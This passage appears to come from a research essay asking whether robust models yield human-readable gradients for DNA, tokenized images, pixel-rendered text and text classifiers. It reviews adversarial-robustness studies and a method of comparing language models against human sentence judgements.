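Majdandzic and colleagues describe the large angles as pervasive, but also conclude that the function a network learns largely aligns with the simplex. The comparison with random vectors supports neither claim strongly. The simplex spans three of the four dimensions, so most random vectors lie fairly close to it, and the trained networks look roughly like random vectors in this respect.

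The correction leaves every swap score unchanged, but it can make a motif easier to see, because the display shows the gradient's entries themselves. Majdandzic and colleagues note that methods which change each letter and run the network again don't need the correction.

This raises a doubt about the result of Koo and colleagues, which came before the correction. By the reasoning of Srinivas and colleagues, training that penalises large gradients should first shrink the part of the gradient that classification doesn't need, including the off-simplex part. Robust training may therefore have produced cleaner pictures partly by removing noise that a single subtraction would also have removed. To settle this, someone would have to compare robust and ordinary networks again using corrected gradients.

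Some of the advantage would probably remain. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of noise. A network that predicts well can still change its output erratically between similar sequences, which makes its gradients unstable. Subtracting the mean doesn't fix this, but training for smoothness might.

Tseng and colleagues designed a network, ARGMINN, in which each first-layer filter learns one distinct motif, and they report that it is robust to both natural and adversarial changes to a sequence. This loosely resembles the finding of Ganz and colleagues that training for readable gradients gives robustness. But ARGMINN is designed to make its motifs readable from its weights, so its robustness doesn't show that readable gradients have the same effect.

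DNA is also easier than English because its motifs stand out from the surrounding letters, most of which do little. Nagai and colleagues point out that the features that determine a regulatory sequence's function are sparse compared with the background. In a film review, nearly every sentence contributes something, and readers may disagree about which words matter most. Film reviews also have no equivalent of a database of known motifs to compare the gradient with.

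### Images made of tokens

A photograph that a model receives as discrete tokens is, in a sense, the reverse of DNA. A discrete image tokenizer is a network that turns a picture into a short sequence of codes from a learned list, called a codebook. It computes a series of vectors, then replaces each with the nearest code. A second network, the detokenizer, turns the codes back into a picture.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) note that the codes these tokenizers produce carry little or no perceptual meaning. They attacked two models that represent each image by 128 codes. Even when the attack failed to change a model's answer, it changed 125 or 126 of the codes on average. Replacing 98% of the words in a review, by contrast, would probably destroy most of its meaning.

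They also trained robust tokenizers, using an objective of the same form as LEAF's, with attacked images in place of misspelt captions. With the original UniTok tokenizer, a perturbation of at most 2/255 per colour value cut accuracy on ImageNet from 67.3% to zero. With a mildly robust version, accuracy was 66.9% on clean images and 31.9% under attack. The robust tokenizers' codes were also much more stable.

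Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not examine whether gradients became more readable, but this would be easy to test with their models, since the gradient with respect to the original pixels can still be displayed as an image. Computing it requires a workaround, because the model replaces each vector with its nearest code, and most tiny changes to a vector leave that code the same. Bhagwatkar and colleagues use the usual workaround, which ignores the replacement when computing gradients. If a robust tokenizer gave recognisable pixel gradients and the original one didn't, it would suggest that a discrete step inside the model does not destroy alignment.

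Reading the codes through the detokenizer would be less reliable. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the original UniTok to make it give a particular wrong label, the picture decoded from the codes still looked like the original, and the model classified that picture correctly. The detokenizer had removed whatever caused the error. Nearest-token projection can likewise hide what a text model responds to, by displaying an ordinary sentence in place of a soft prompt that does something quite different.

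### Text made of pixels

A model can also take in text as an image. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, a language model that takes pictures of sentences as input and learns by filling in hidden patches. DeepSeek-OCR (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) compresses pictures of pages into a small number of vectors and recovers the text from them.

The original question applies literally to such a model. One can train it to be robust to small changes in pixels, display its gradient and see whether the gradient traces the letters of "dull". It could well do so, because letters consist of edges, and the gradients of robust image classifiers tend to follow edges.

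Following the gradient until the image shows another class is harder to carry over to pictures of text. Similar animals look similar, and many intermediate pictures between a dog and a cat look partly like each. The shape of a written word isn't related to its meaning in this way. "Dull" looks like "full" but is closer in meaning to "boring". As the strokes of "dull" gradually turn into those of "brilliant", the picture passes through illegible marks rather than words for films of middling quality. A small step toward "brilliant" would therefore do little to raise the model's "positive" score.

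Neither the discreteness of text nor the fact that tokens are meaningful can fully explain why text is harder. Rendering a sentence as pixels removes both, but a word's shape is still almost unrelated to its meaning. Embeddings partly fix this by placing words with similar uses near each other, but people can't see the embedding space.

### Whether to drop the question or move it

One strong view is that the question is ill-formed for text. "Perceptually aligned" means that a gradient looks like something, which a vector in embedding space does not. The vector can be translated into words, but images need no such step, so the result can't count as evidence for or against the same phenomenon in text.

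The best reply is that one can state the question without mentioning what anything looks like. Do people identify the class more often from the gradients of robust models than from those of ordinary models, when the same procedure displays both and random vectors provide the baseline? This question has a definite answer for images, DNA and text. A defender of the strong view can still correctly say that reading a word is not perceiving a shape, but this is mainly a reason to choose a different name for the property.

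On a weak view, the question makes sense, but researchers should ask it about something other than the gradient at a single token. The main candidates are patterns across many tokens and the model's internal vectors.

Internal vectors are continuous and represent a sentence in context. In this setting, the method of Ganz and colleagues made a review classifier more robust. But people can't see an internal vector any more than they can see an embedding. Someone has to decode it into words, and the decoder may supply the meaning, as the word-frequency guess and the fluency filter probably did when Gabrielli and his co-authors reconstructed stories.

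Patterns across many tokens seem more promising, mainly because they need no decoder. The counterpart of a DNA display is a long review in which each word is shaded darker the more the output depends on it. In a five-token review, a single random highlight would land on "dull" one time in five. In a 200-token review where six tokens carry the writer's opinion, the chance of highlighting exactly those six at random is one in 82 billion, the same as for the DNA motif. The reader sees the same words for every model and only the shading differs, so it doesn't matter that each word is already meaningful.

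The main objection is that shading scores each word separately. Nagai and colleagues make this point about DNA, where such scores can't capture how motifs work together or how much their spacing matters. In "not a dull moment", the opinion depends on the combination of words, and dark shading on "not" and "dull" would look the same whether the model combined them correctly or counted each as negative. A good match with readers' choices would show that the model relies on the right words, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model interprets them.

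### What readable image gradients were evidence for

Readable image gradients attracted interest mainly because they suggested that robust networks rely on features that people also use, such as the outline of an animal. If the goal is to learn whether a text model also relies on features that people use, there may be better tests than inspecting its gradients.

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* (2023), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues compared language models with human judgements using only the models' outputs. They looked for pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order of probability. They took some pairs from existing text and made others by replacing words in a natural sentence so that one model assigned the result a much lower probability than the original, while the other assigned it a probability at least as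 high. People then judged which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter.

At least one model's judgment must differ from a given person's on any such pair, so a few judgments can separate models that look equally good on ordinary text. Golan and colleagues compared nine models, from simple word counts to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. GPT-2's judgments matched people's most often, but people clearly rejected some of them. Reznik and colleagues used much the same idea when they had people settle disagreements between two robust image classifiers.

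This method avoids most of the problems with text gradients. It needs no small steps, decoder or list of approved paraphrases, and the search can find failures that nobody thought to test for. The argument from meaningful units doesn't apply either, because both sentences in a pair consist of ordinary words and the question is which one people prefer.

It didn't test robustness, however, because the nine models differed in design and size, and none was a robust copy of another. They are also much weaker than the language models of 2026, so GPT-2's failures are weak evidence about current systems. The method would be more informative if applied to a robust text classifier and the ordinary model it came from. Researchers could search for short reviews that the two classify differently and ask people which label is right. If people agreed with the robust model much more often, that would be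 evidence that robust training had made its features more human-like.

Even then, the result would concern only the model's answers, and the image classifiers of Reznik and colleagues and of Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that humanlike answers and readable gradients don't always occur together. A readable gradient also shows what the model relies on in a particular input, which a comparison of answers doesn't. A text model might agree with people on every disputed pair and still have unreadable gradients, so anyone who wanted to know why it had rejected a particular review would need another method.
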